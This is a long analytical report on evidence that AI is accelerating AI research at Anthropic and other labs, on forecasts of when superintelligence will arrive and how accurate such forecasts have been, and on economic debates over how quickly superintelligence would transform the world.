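The uncertainty is wider than the confidence interval. Other reasonable analyses gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. If the earlier scores were too low, some of the apparent acceleration isn't real. METR also accepts that Anthropic may have been unusually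 slow between 2023 and 2025, and Naam argues that much of the later acceleration was Anthropic catching up with its competitors. METR's overall judgement is "around twice", but it would not be surprised by 1.3x or 3x, and it says its team still disagrees about the evidence.

METR guesses that AI caused most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, mainly because it is confident that training compute did not start growing faster. Other causes probably mattered a good deal in late 2025. If compute growth did stay the same, software progress must have sped up by more than overall progress did. For example, suppose training compute had been growing 4.5x a year and algorithmic efficiency 3x, which are typical industry estimates. Software would then have to improve about three times as fast as before to make overall progress 1.9 times as fast with no change in compute growth.

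AI may not have caused all of the acceleration. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of it, as Naam notes. METR's finding doesn't rule this out, because it concerns only training compute, and a company can also spend more on staff, data and experiments.

Interviewees told METR that AI mostly helps human researchers and does not yet make the most important contributions to training by itself. They also saw early signs that this could change. METR found no obvious shortage of chips, data or new ideas that would hold Anthropic back over the next 12 months. But it says it isn't confident in that conclusion, and it changed its mind about the possible bottlenecks several times as it got more information.

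### What outsiders cannot check

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Mowshowitz quotes METR as saying that the full version was about 100 pages long. The deletions included key intermediate measurements, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Outsiders therefore can't test the 80% figure or use Anthropic's data to calculate $r$, the number that matters most for whether the loop could sustain itself. Anthropic also cancelled a planned check of how it divides its compute between making models more capable and making them safer.

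Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the deletions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said that revealing what drives the speed-up would show competitors how to go faster, which would make the risks worse. The argument is reasonable, but it applies to almost everything a government would need to know, so at most it justifies withholding the evidence from the public rather than from governments.

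An earlier episode shows how much private evidence a public report can leave out. Anthropic's public risk report in August described a large speed-up from AI that fell short of a doubling. According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, a confidential version gave a central estimate just below a doubling and said that the company might plausibly have passed that level. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the confidential version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought that those models might already have crossed the company's own early-warning threshold.

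### How much does AI help the people who use it?

Individual researchers report much larger gains than METR found for the company. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026), Anthropic staff using its best internal model said in informal polls in October that it made them about 12 times as productive on average. That was double what they had said about Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treats the polls as very weak evidence. People answered quickly, and a researcher who writes code 12 times as fast may still have to wait just as long for chips to finish an experiment.

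People may also mean different things by these multiples. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* proposes a strict interpretation of the earlier 4x figure, under which AI would have to be as valuable to Anthropic as having every technical employee do four hours' work in each hour, including meetings and thinking. The post argues that a true 4x in this sense is very unlikely. METR had criticised an earlier Anthropic survey in May for its small sample, its coarse questions and the way it framed them.

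Controlled experiments avoid these problems but have others. Using data from early 2025, METR found that AI tools made experienced open-source programmers about 20% slower. It began a larger experiment with newer tools that August, but by February 2026 it had concluded that the results were unreliable (*We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, 2026). Participants had to do some of their tasks without AI, and people willing to do that become harder to find as AI improves. Among those who took part, 30% to 50% said they held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. AI probably helped most on those tasks, so METR calls its estimate a likely lower bound on the true effect.

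In METR's spring 2026 survey, technical workers reported gains of 1.4x to 2x. METR warns that people are bad at answering complicated numerical questions about their own productivity, but these figures are lower than Anthropic's.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* also reports that the average engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in the years before AI agents. The company says this almost certainly overstates the real gain, since it measures quantity rather than quality. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, argues that the figure still implies an uplift above 2x for Anthropic's researchers under standard economic assumptions, if a line of code is worth as much as it used to be. Others at METR disagree. There is some reason to doubt that code has kept its value, since METR's *Notes* include a March 2026 finding that the maintainers of software projects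 would reject about half of the AI-written changes that pass a standard benchmark's tests. Anthropic's engineers did accept the code in its count, but they may have become less demanding.

The resources companies devote to AI help may be better evidence than what their staff say about it. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute used for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. Willison (2026) describes an OpenAI chart in which the median researcher's use of AI agents rose from almost nothing in February to about $600 a day by late August. OpenAI could have used those chips for experiments, so it evidently thinks the agents are at least as useful. It could be mistaken, though, and the 100-fold increase must have started from a tiny share.

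### The case that the loop is too weak

Naam estimates that the loop is 5 to 10 times too weak to sustain itself. In the economists' calculation, a shortfall that large would mean AI has made research only about 1.3x to 1.6x as productive since early 2025. That is below what Anthropic's staff have reported but overlaps with the range in METR's survey, so Naam's estimate is not unreasonable. However, the estimate assumes $r$ is about 1, and a higher value would shrink the shortfall in proportion.

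Naam's main evidence is the gap between benchmarks and real work described in the last section, 33-fold at OpenAI and 41-fold at Google. He had already adjusted OpenAI's results upwards to allow for faulty tools and ambiguous or impossible tasks, so he did not choose the least flattering number. He also finds that the original *AI 2027* scenario overestimated the length of real tasks more than 100-fold.

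Part of the gap arises because METR times newcomers to a project, and an expert who knows the project well can be up to ten times faster. Allowing for the full tenfold difference would still leave AI about three or four times worse at real work than the benchmark suggests. Researchers may also give better models harder or vaguer tasks, which would hide some of the improvement.

AI could speed up research a lot even if it can only handle short tasks. Naam's figures describe what AI can do reliably by itself, whereas METR found that most of the benefit at Anthropic comes from AI helping people. A researcher who hands over 50 ten-minute jobs a day could save a lot of time. But this argument supports the speed-up so far better than it supports the loop, because AI would have to take over long pieces of research for the loop to run without adding people. Naam finds that at OpenAI the length of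 task AI could handle grew much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend predicts. Five months of data from one company can't establish a trend, but the replies to Naam answer this part of his case least well.

Google DeepMind's experience also differs from Anthropic's. In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own progress, even though AI was writing most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). Its internal measure of capabilities had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, but Google DeepMind attributed this to more compute and organisational investment.

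In an interview that The News International reported in late November, however, one of the lab's leaders, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains. Both statements could be true if AI's help only made up for ideas getting harder to find, or if it became important after the October analysis. We can't tell without new figures, but the October analysis deserves more weight than his interview remark because it is a careful measurement.

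If Google DeepMind's result is right, writing most of the code with AI is not enough to speed up a company's progress. The result also makes it more likely that some of Anthropic's acceleration came from catching up. The companies hold data that would help settle this. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to publish how fast their algorithms are improving and how they divide research spending among people, experiments and AI agents. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider making such reports compulsory.

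## When do forecasters expect superintelligence, and how accurate have they been?

METR's study of Anthropic brought several well-known forecasts forward within days. In August 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo had given even odds that a superhuman AI researcher would arrive before 2029, and Eli Lifland's median was about 2030. By 10 November, Lifland and colleagues all thought it would probably arrive in 2027. In spring 2026, however, a large panel of experts had said AGI was most likely to arrive around the middle of the century.

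Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher on OpenAI's board, has made a more aggressive forecast than the AI Futures Project. In an interview covered in Mowshowitz's *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026), he put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if developers don't slow down. Mowshowitz gives slightly less than even odds to a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, and worries that some people now treat superintelligence that year as the default. Dwarkesh Patel expects AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030, according to The Long Game's *Dwarkesh Patel on the World After AI's Next Leap*.

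Leaders of AI companies were giving early dates well before November. Anthropic has predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027, which Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* judged unlikely. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, allowed for a later date in an interview summarised in Mowshowitz's *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei* (2026). Jack Clark, another Anthropic founder, puts the chance of recursive self-improvement by the end of 2028 at 60%, according to the show notes of Shapira's *Eliezer Yudkowsky Post-Debate Reaction, Elon's New Frenemy* (2026). Sam Altman of OpenAI has set an internal goal of a truly automated AI researcher by March 2028 but admitted that the company might fail completely at this, as Ekko Noticias' *Un experto en IA predijo que la IA acabaría con la humanidad* reported.

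The table adds two forecasts with later dates. One is from the blogger Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, and the other is from the panel described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

| Forecaster and date | Milestone | Forecast | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
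| The same | Top-expert-dominating AI | 35–65% before 2028 | The same |
| Christiano, November 2026 | Superintelligence | About 1 in 3 within a year | No slowdown |
| Mowshowitz, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Somewhat under 50% in 2027 | Later if companies or governments limit progress |
| Patel, November 2026 | AI as good as the best experts in every field | By 2030 | None stated |
| Clark, by May 2026 | Recursive self-improvement | 60% by the end of 2028 | None stated |
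| Amodei, February 2026 | "Country of geniuses" in a data centre | 90% within ten years, probably within a few | None stated |
| Alexander, 2026 | AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs | 25% by 2027, 50% by 2034, 75% by 2045 | None stated |
| Panel's experts, April–May 2026 | AGI, as the panel defines it | 80% before 2100; median 2050 | The median assumes it arrives before 2100 |
| Panel's superforecasters, April–May 2026 | The same | 80% before 2100; median 2047 | The same |

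### What changed in November

Christiano gave two reasons for his forecast. In the previous two months AI had become far better at research in mathematics and computer science, and METR had found that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled despite diminishing returns and limited compute. He expects automation to rapidly increase both the amount and the quality of the work that goes into AI research. He also said that the most obvious mistake in his past forecasts was underestimating the speed of progress.

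The one-in-three figure is his personal estimate of the probability of AI that is much better than people at almost everything. Such AI is harder to achieve than top-expert-dominating AI, so it makes sense that his probability is a little below the AI Futures Project's range.

Lifland and colleagues used several methods to forecast when a superhuman AI researcher would arrive. A straight-line extrapolation of AI's research taste gave July or September 2027, while extrapolating staff reports of their own productivity gave mid-2028. Their full model gave February 2027, but only after they discarded every simulated run that didn't match METR's estimate of how much AI was speeding up progress. Few runs matched, so the February date depends on an unusual set of simulations and on METR's estimate being right. When they also required a smaller speed-up in May, the model's dates moved later.

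Eight days after the AI Futures Project's post, OpenAI published richer data than METR had been able to, and found only a small increase in its own rate of progress on a measure similar to METR's, Mother Jones reported. Since METR's report was the biggest reason for the AI Futures Project's change, the OpenAI result should reverse some of it. Mother Jones also found that most people in AI safety still expect the extreme risks to be a few years away rather than a few months.

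Mowshowitz argues instead that the forecasters should have changed their forecasts earlier. He notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15x to 1.3x this year, although Anthropic had reported at least 1.5x six weeks before METR's study came out. If he is right, part of November's jump came from forecasters catching up with evidence they already had. The forecasters in the first few rows of the table were all reacting to the same report, so those rows shouldn't count as separate confirmations of a date around 2027.

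### The expert panel

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel regularly surveys AI scientists, industry leaders, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters (people with excellent records at predicting world events). Its eighth wave ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. The organisers defined AGI as a system that is on sale, costs no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour, and beats the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation.

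Panellists estimated the chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that such a system existed. The median expert said 80%. Panellists then estimated the year, assuming that this would happen. The median expert said 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065.

It is easy to misread 2050 as the year by which experts think AGI is as likely as not. They gave even odds for 2050 only on the assumption that AGI arrives this century, so the overall chance by then is about $0.8 \times 0.5 = 40\%$. The chance by 2039 is about 20%, and it reaches 50% only in the late 2050s. (These are rough figures, because they multiply the medians of two separate answers.)

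Critics have objected to the wording of the panel's questions since its first wave in 2025. One question offered three scenarios for 2030, and even in the "slow" one AI could do about half of all freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person eight hours. They said that someone who expected less progress had no option to choose. A survey co-author replied that panellists only had to pick the best match, so a sceptic could choose "slow". That is true, but calling such a scenario slow may still have influenced what people thought was normal.

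A second, more damaging objection was that the organisers had asked what share of the panel would eventually pick each scenario, but presented the answers as probabilities. Someone who is certain that 30% of panellists will choose "slow" gives the same answer as someone who is barely confident of it, so the answer isn't a probability. The organisers accepted the objection and corrected their report.

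The 2026 question about AGI avoids that mistake by asking for a probability. But it still depends on when a majority of panellists will agree that AGI exists, and people disagree even about what AI can do now. In 2025, some panellists thought AI had already reached the "slow" scenario for 2030. The panel might therefore take some years to agree that AGI has arrived, which would make the forecast later without any difference of opinion about the technology.

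### Why 2027 and 2050 are so far apart

Different definitions account for only a few of the 23 years between the forecasts. A superhuman AI researcher is a narrower milestone than the panel's AGI, but the AI Futures Project also gives roughly even odds that AI will match *top* experts at virtually everything before 2028, which takes more skill than beating the 90th percentile. The panel's AGI must also be cheap, on sale and good enough to convince most of the panel. If meeting those extra requirements took two to four years, someone who shared the AI Futures Project's view of the technology would answer the panel's question with a date around 2030. The panel's answer also allows for regulation and other deliberate delays, which the 2027 forecast leaves out, but those delays would have to be very long to move the date from 2030 to 2050.

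The effect of the survey's date is harder to estimate. Lifland's median moved three years earlier between August and November, and the same shift would move the panel's expert forecast from 2050 to 2047. But the wait he expected fell from about four years to less than one, and if the experts' wait shrank by the same proportion, their forecast would now be the early 2030s.

Expert forecasts of when superintelligence will arrive probably change slowly. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that experts who were surveyed in both mid-2025 and spring 2026 barely raised their estimate of AI's impact by 2040, from 7.86 to 8.06 on a ten-point scale, despite rapid progress between the surveys. The question was about impact rather than dates, but the small change suggests that these experts change their minds slowly.

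So most of the gap is probably real disagreement. Some of it concerns the next few years, and there the evidence is already going against the experts. The median expert gave even odds that by 2030 an AI would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a person eight hours. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. Even at the older, slower pace of one doubling every seven months, the record would reach eight hours in autumn 2027. The superforecasters said 2028, which is closer to the trend. Before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes, close to the 3.4 hours the experts expected by the end of the year.

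The other part concerns what benchmarks show about real work. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* notes that someone can expect rapid benchmark gains and still think AGI is decades away. Ege Erdil, who co-founded the AI company Mechanize, holds roughly this view. Fast progress on benchmarks won't persuade someone who doubts that they measure the right thing. Data from inside companies, like the data Naam uses, would be more relevant.

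Alexander helped write *AI 2027*, but his median forecast for AI that can do most knowledge work is 2034, with wide uncertainty. He allows for a compute shortage around 2028 and for slower AI progress near the top of the human range, where there is less training data. He calls the speed of recursive self-improvement one of the biggest gaps in his understanding.

### From 2027 to the 2030s and back

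*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes in detail a scenario in which coding agents speed up AI research, an intelligence explosion follows in 2027, and superintelligence arrives by early 2028. Kokotajlo and his colleagues thought 2027 was the single most likely year, though many readers took it as their central estimate. Their medians were later. Kokotajlo's had already slipped to 2028 by the time the scenario came out in April 2025, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. If a forecaster thinks AGI might take decades, the chance of those late dates makes the median later than the most likely year.

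Forecasts then moved later. Greenblatt argued in Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) that fully automating AI research before 2028 would probably require a breakthrough that broke the existing trend. In December the AI Futures Project released a new model, *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), which put full automation of coding three to five years later than its old model had. The Japanese technology editor Isshiki (一色, 2026), in *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？*, gave the new model's representative dates as May 2031 for an automated coder and July 2034 for superintelligence. Some newspapers reported the change in dates as a retraction.

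By April the forecasts were getting earlier again. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote that coding agents had improved faster than they expected. Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, had reached $2.5 billion in annualised revenue nine months after its release. The forecast dates moved slightly earlier in the August update and much earlier in November's.

One of the main reasons the forecasters pushed back their dates in December was that they now expected less help from AI before it could do all the coding. METR's estimate contradicts that assumption more directly than any other. If OpenAI's weaker result proves more typical, the December model will look better than it does now.

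### Grading the scenario

The AI Futures Project also checks *AI 2027* against events. It estimated that events were moving at about 65% of the scenario's pace in early 2026, and at 70–90% by August. Second Thoughts, an AI newsletter, objected that the 65% mostly reflected benchmark scores and data centre construction. On uplift, which matters most to the scenario, the actual figure was only 17% of what was predicted. The forecasters replied that revenue, a good test of usefulness, had since overtaken the scenario. They had imagined the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, and Anthropic was earning around $65 billion.

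They concede the point about uplift, partly because they now think AI was helping less in 2025 than they assumed when they wrote the scenario. They also overestimated how much the public would care about AI. In the scenario, China merged its AI companies' efforts into one national project by mid-2026, but there is no sign of this. The scenario was more accurate about hacking. FutureSearch, which worked on the scenario's timelines, found that Claude Mythos Preview's ability to break into software had emerged from general improvements in coding and reasoning, much as the scenario described.

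By November, the group had reversed its assessment of how much AI was speeding up research. It had earlier graded this speed-up as far behind the scenario, but METR's figures now implied that it was five months ahead. AI improved a lot over those months, but so large a reversal also shows how poorly anyone can measure the speed-up. Expressing progress as a single percentage of the scenario's pace obscures this uncertainty because it averages easily counted quantities, such as revenue, with one that forecasters are largely guessing.

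### How other forecasts have fared

Forecasters have underestimated AI progress more often than they have overestimated it. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored 18 months of forecasts and found that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most and AI experts somewhat less. Company leaders were the main group to overestimate it, and only slightly. Amodei, for example, predicted in 2025 that AI would write 90% of code within three to six months. He says this came true at Anthropic, but it didn't happen across the industry in that time.

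An earlier tournament, held in 2022 with 169 experts and superforecasters, produced a similar pattern. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to the progress that occurred on four AI benchmarks, and experts had given 24.6%. The same forecasters overestimated progress on green hydrogen and on capturing carbon dioxide from the air, so they weren't simply pessimistic about technology.

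The results below come from these sources and from Epoch AI's analysis of a survey of 421 people, most of them junior AI professionals.

| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Gold-level AI at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% (superforecasters), 8.6% (experts) | July 2025 |
| Best score on FrontierMath, a hard maths benchmark, by end of 2025 | 40% | 40.7% |
| The same benchmark by end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September |
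| AI solves a famous open maths problem | About 2054 (AI researchers) | September 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, end of 2025 | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's most important problem, end of 2025 | 2% | About 0.6% |

Todd expected faster progress than most forecasters did, but his forecasts were still too slow. He says that in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one, and the new trend held. He also underestimated how quickly low benchmark scores can rise. Going from 2% to 4% can represent as much progress as going from 10% to 20%. His forecasts improved after he corrected both mistakes.

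### Why the misses don't settle the date

Repeated errors in the same direction are a good reason to expect AI sooner. If the panel's experts assume, as Todd mistakenly did, that progress will fall back to an older trend, then 2050 is too late. Their forecast for eight-hour tasks suggests that many of them assume this. But someone who already extrapolates the faster trend has made this correction, and would count the same evidence twice by choosing an even earlier date.

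The mistakes we can see so far are also biased towards forecasts that were too late. AI researchers expected a famous maths problem to remain unsolved until 2054, and in 2026 we could see that they were wrong. If another forecast for 2054 is too early, nobody will know until then. Questions with a fixed deadline, such as revenue at the end of 2025, don't have this problem, and people underestimated several of those too. So the bias probably exaggerates the pattern of underestimation but doesn't fully explain it.

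Readers also can't use forecasters' accuracy on short-term questions to decide whom to trust about superintelligence. In the 2022 tournament, people's short-term accuracy had almost no correlation with their views on long-term risks. In the survey of 421 people, those who expected AI to outperform workers at every task by 2030 were no more accurate about 2025 than those who expected it later. Someone can predict next year's benchmark scores well and still be wrong about how much skill AI needs to take over research.

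The forecasters who expected little change in GDP or employment by now have also been right, so they haven't underestimated everything. This isn't evidence against superintelligence in 2027, since AI could reach it in a laboratory before the economy changed much.

Company leaders were the most accurate forecasters in Todd's scoring, but what they predicted would happen in six months tended to take six to 18 months. If their longer forecasts are off by the same factor, something they expect in two years could take two to six years.

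## Would superintelligence change the world quickly?

Many policies depend both on when superintelligence arrives and on how quickly it changes the world afterwards. Someone could expect it in 2027 and still expect the economy of 2035 to look much like today's, because hospitals, factories and courts change slowly. A government that overhauls unemployment insurance by 2029 is assuming that superintelligence is near and that firms will replace workers soon after it arrives. Only the first assumption is needed to justify making AI companies guard their models better, since a thief could use a stolen model straight away.

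Experts disagree even more about how quickly superintelligence would change the world than about when it will arrive. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) collected forecasts ranging from 0.1% to 30% for how much AI will add to annual growth over the next decade.

### The country of geniuses

Amodei makes the best-known case for fast change in *Machines of Loving Grace*. He imagines an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, can do anything a person can do through a computer, and can work alone for weeks. Its owner could run millions of copies, each thinking 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. He calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", and predicts that it would achieve in five to ten years the progress in biology that would otherwise take 50 to 100.

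Amodei argues that biology is short of talent. Biologists make about one major discovery a year, such as the gene-editing technique CRISPR, and these discoveries account for perhaps half of all progress in biology. The same few people often make them, and often later than they could have. Biologists had known about the bacterial system behind CRISPR since the 1980s but took another 25 years to turn it into a tool. Amodei thinks that with many more brilliant researchers, such discoveries could come at least ten times as fast. That is plausible for CRISPR, but his examples are all ideas that worked, and nobody knows how many other discoveries only need someone clever enough to make them.

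Even so, he rejects the idea that the world would change within days, and his optimistic scenario takes most of a decade. Cells grow at their own speed, clinical trials take years, and some systems are too chaotic for anyone to predict.

Amodei is also unsure how soon revenue would follow the technology. In an early 2026 interview with Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, he guessed that the country of geniuses was one to two years away, but that trillions of dollars in revenue might take another year or two, or conceivably five. Covid vaccines took a year and a half to reach the public, and health workers are still trying to eradicate polio decades after the first vaccine. Anthropic has to order data centres a year or two in advance, and Amodei said the company would go bankrupt if he bought $1 trillion of computing a year and revenue came to only $800 billion.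 He has therefore ordered much less.

Patel objected that people use slow adoption as an excuse for AI that isn't good enough yet. He pointed out that companies routinely hire people, even though hiring is expensive and risky. An AI could read all of a company's messages in minutes, and the company could copy one that had already proved itself. Amodei replied that large firms still have to get new tools past their lawyers and security staff and then roll them out to thousands of employees. Both points seem right. A much better AI would remove many of the obstacles to its own adoption, but people would still have to approve the contract.

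### When machines can build machines

Economic models predict explosive growth if AI can replace workers rather than just help them. A country can't double its workforce in a few years, but it can double its chips and run twice as many AI workers on them. Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* identifies this as the cause of explosive growth in a range of standard models. Epoch AI was surprised by how quickly such growth appeared in its own model.

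In the simplest case, machines do all the work and the economy reinvests its output in more machines. If the stock of machines, including factories and power stations, doubles every $T$ years, the annual growth rate is

$$g = 2^{1/T} - 1$$

Doubling every ten years means growing 7% a year, and doubling every year means growing 100%. Growth is therefore limited by how fast machines can physically make more machines, although superintelligence could speed this up.

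Robots matter a great deal to the economic argument. Trammell and Korinek find that fully automating production would dramatically raise growth by itself, while automating research alone might not. Superintelligence in a data centre would start with research, and would need robots or a great many cooperative people to build anything.

Forethought's *Once AI research is automated will AI progress accelerate* makes a similar comparison for AI progress. It estimates a chance of about 50% that better software alone could sustain accelerating progress, compared with about 65% for better chip technology and 80% for producing more chips. This ordering makes an explosion within months seem less likely, because the feedback loop most likely to sustain itself depends on factories, which are slow to build.

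*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models faster growth by assuming that research in each sector helps the others. Higher output also pays for more research. In the model, growth explodes if these two effects together outweigh the tendency of new ideas to get harder to find. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, AI does all software research and only 5% of the work in other sectors, and the economy reaches a "singularity" within six years. At that point growth heads towards infinity, and the model stops describing a possible economy.

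### Why the slowest task matters

Other economists doubt that AI will take over enough of the work soon enough. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, treat the economy as a chain of tasks in which more of one can only partly make up for less of another. An airline with unlimited planes still needs pilots. They measure this with the elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$, and set it at 0.3, where anything below 1 means that every task is essential. If AI makes infinitely productive the tasks that account for a share $s$ of GDP, and nothing else changes, output grows by a factor of

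$$\left(\frac{1}{1-s}\right)^{\sigma/(1-\sigma)}$$

The table shows how little this can be.

| What AI does at infinite productivity | $\sigma = 0.3$ | $\sigma = 0.5$ | $\sigma = 0.75$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software (2% of GDP) | 1.01x | 1.02x | 1.06x |
| All cognitive labour (a third of GDP) | 1.2x | 1.5x | 3.4x |
| Everything except 5% of the economy | 3.6x | 20x | 8,000x |

With $\sigma$ at 0.3, free and unlimited cognitive labour would raise output by less than a fifth. This assumes that everyone else stays in their present jobs, and the gain would be larger if displaced office workers moved into work that AI couldn't do. Even so, a gain of a fifth spread over ten years would nearly double the American growth rate of about 2%.

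The last row shows that the disagreement is about how fast automation will happen. If AI and robots took over 95% of the economy within ten years, output would rise by about 14% a year even at the lowest elasticity in the table. Weak links make growth slow only if automation is slow, and Davidson and colleagues agree that bottlenecks don't prevent an explosion if automation is fast enough.

Jones and Tonetti estimate how quickly AI will change the economy from how quickly machines have improved in the past. In American business since 1950, machines have improved about 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people at the tasks they do. If AI continues that pattern, annual economic growth reaches only 2.5% by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than they would be at today's growth rate. In their other scenario, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer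 industry, 9.5 points a year faster than people. Growth then passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040.

AI has improved much faster than either figure. For example, the compute needed to match GPT-2 has fallen by more than half each year. This makes the slower scenario a poor guide to a world with superintelligence, although the comparison is loose because AI is only one technology and the figures cover all the machines in the economy. Even in the faster scenario, there is no explosion in the next few years.

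The MIT economist Daron Acemoglu is more pessimistic. He estimates that AI will raise American productivity by a total of 0.71% over ten years, according to AI Frontiers. He expects AI to learn tasks with a clear measure of success, such as computing a tax return, but to add little to work like diagnosing a patient or teaching teenagers. His estimate depends on AI staying mediocre at such work for a decade. It is therefore a forecast that superintelligence won't arrive, and is little help in predicting what would happen if it did.

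*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that somebody has to check AI's work. This still applies if AI is better than people at everything. If AI does 99% of a job and people must verify the result, the job can't be finished faster than they can check it. How much checking people insist on is partly a choice, and a company or an army under pressure from a rival might do less.

### AI as a normal technology

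The most influential case for slow change is *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay by the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, so they expect AI to transform society. They distinguish the invention of a method from the products people build with it, and both from the adoption of those products. In slides for the World Bank, Narayanan uses language models as the example of an invention and an AI code editor as the product. Early adopters then use the editor to make simple apps, and later people change how they work to suit it. Each step takes its own time, and better models directly speed up only invention.

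Narayanan has kept to this view through 2026. In an interview with Mounk, *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*, he said that the large effects, good and bad, would take decades because so many things have to go right before a capable model becomes a useful one. In *At a glance*, Narayanan and Kapoor list essays from the summer, including one arguing that AI won't replace software engineers and another reporting that AI agents couldn't yet do open-ended AI research.

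Narayanan's reply to people who saw an intelligence explosion in Anthropic's data on automation doesn't depend on AI staying weak. He points out that many software teams now have AI write nearly all their code, yet they still need engineers and deliver only moderately faster. He expects the same in other fields, with AI doing whatever people can specify as a task and people doing the essential but hard-to-describe work in between.

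But much of that in-between work, such as deciding what to do next or noticing that the client wanted something else, is cognitive, and a superintelligence would also be better at it than people. So part of the argument amounts to a prediction that superintelligence is further away than it looks. The part about law, trust and accountability would still hold after superintelligence arrived. For example, a hospital may have to employ a doctor who can be sued, however good the machine is.

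Narayanan, the leading advocate of slow change, also makes an exception for a fully closed loop, in which AI builds its successors without human involvement. He thinks that involvement keeps people in control, and that a closed loop could end that control. He considers the loop a better target for regulation than compute thresholds or superintelligence. He therefore accepts that something important could happen inside an AI company before the rest of the economy has changed much.

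### Code, customers and theorems

The best test so far of whether faster work produces more results comes from software. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. It compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similar one from a year earlier, when fewer people had such tools. Developers who used every generation of tool, up to agents that work alone, wrote about 17 times as many lines of code, saved 2.8 times as many sets of changes, worked on 1.5 times as many projects, and published only 1.3 times as many releases.

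The study estimates an elasticity of 0.25 between AI's output and the human work that follows it, such as reviewing code. Put that into the formula above and suppose that writing code is half of the effort behind a release. Free, instant code would then raise output by only 26%, close to the 30% that the researchers found. (Their own model has several stages, so this is just a rough check.)

More new apps appeared in most of the four app marketplaces that Demirer and colleagues examined, but total use of new apps in their first three months didn't rise in any of them. The researchers can't tell whether the extra apps are poor or people haven't found them yet. They also have no data on software that companies write for themselves or sell to other companies, where much of the benefit could be. Counting releases also misses any increase in what each one contains. Still, if AI has such a modest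 effect on finished products in the industry where it is most advanced, other industries probably won't change faster with AI of the same quality.

Spending on AI is growing fast but is still small compared with the world's wages. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from about $10 billion at the start of 2026 to around $65 billion in September, which suggests that customers find its products useful. But $65 billion is only about 0.13% of the world's wage bill, which Patel puts at $50 trillion. AI revenue starting at $65 billion would take almost three years to match that bill if it grew tenfold a year, and about six if it grew threefold, which Amodei considers possible for a company that already earns hundreds of billions. Business surveys also fit a slow start. In May, AI Frontiers cited census data showing that fewer than 10% of American firms in most sectors used AI, and judged that the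 sceptics had the stronger case so far.

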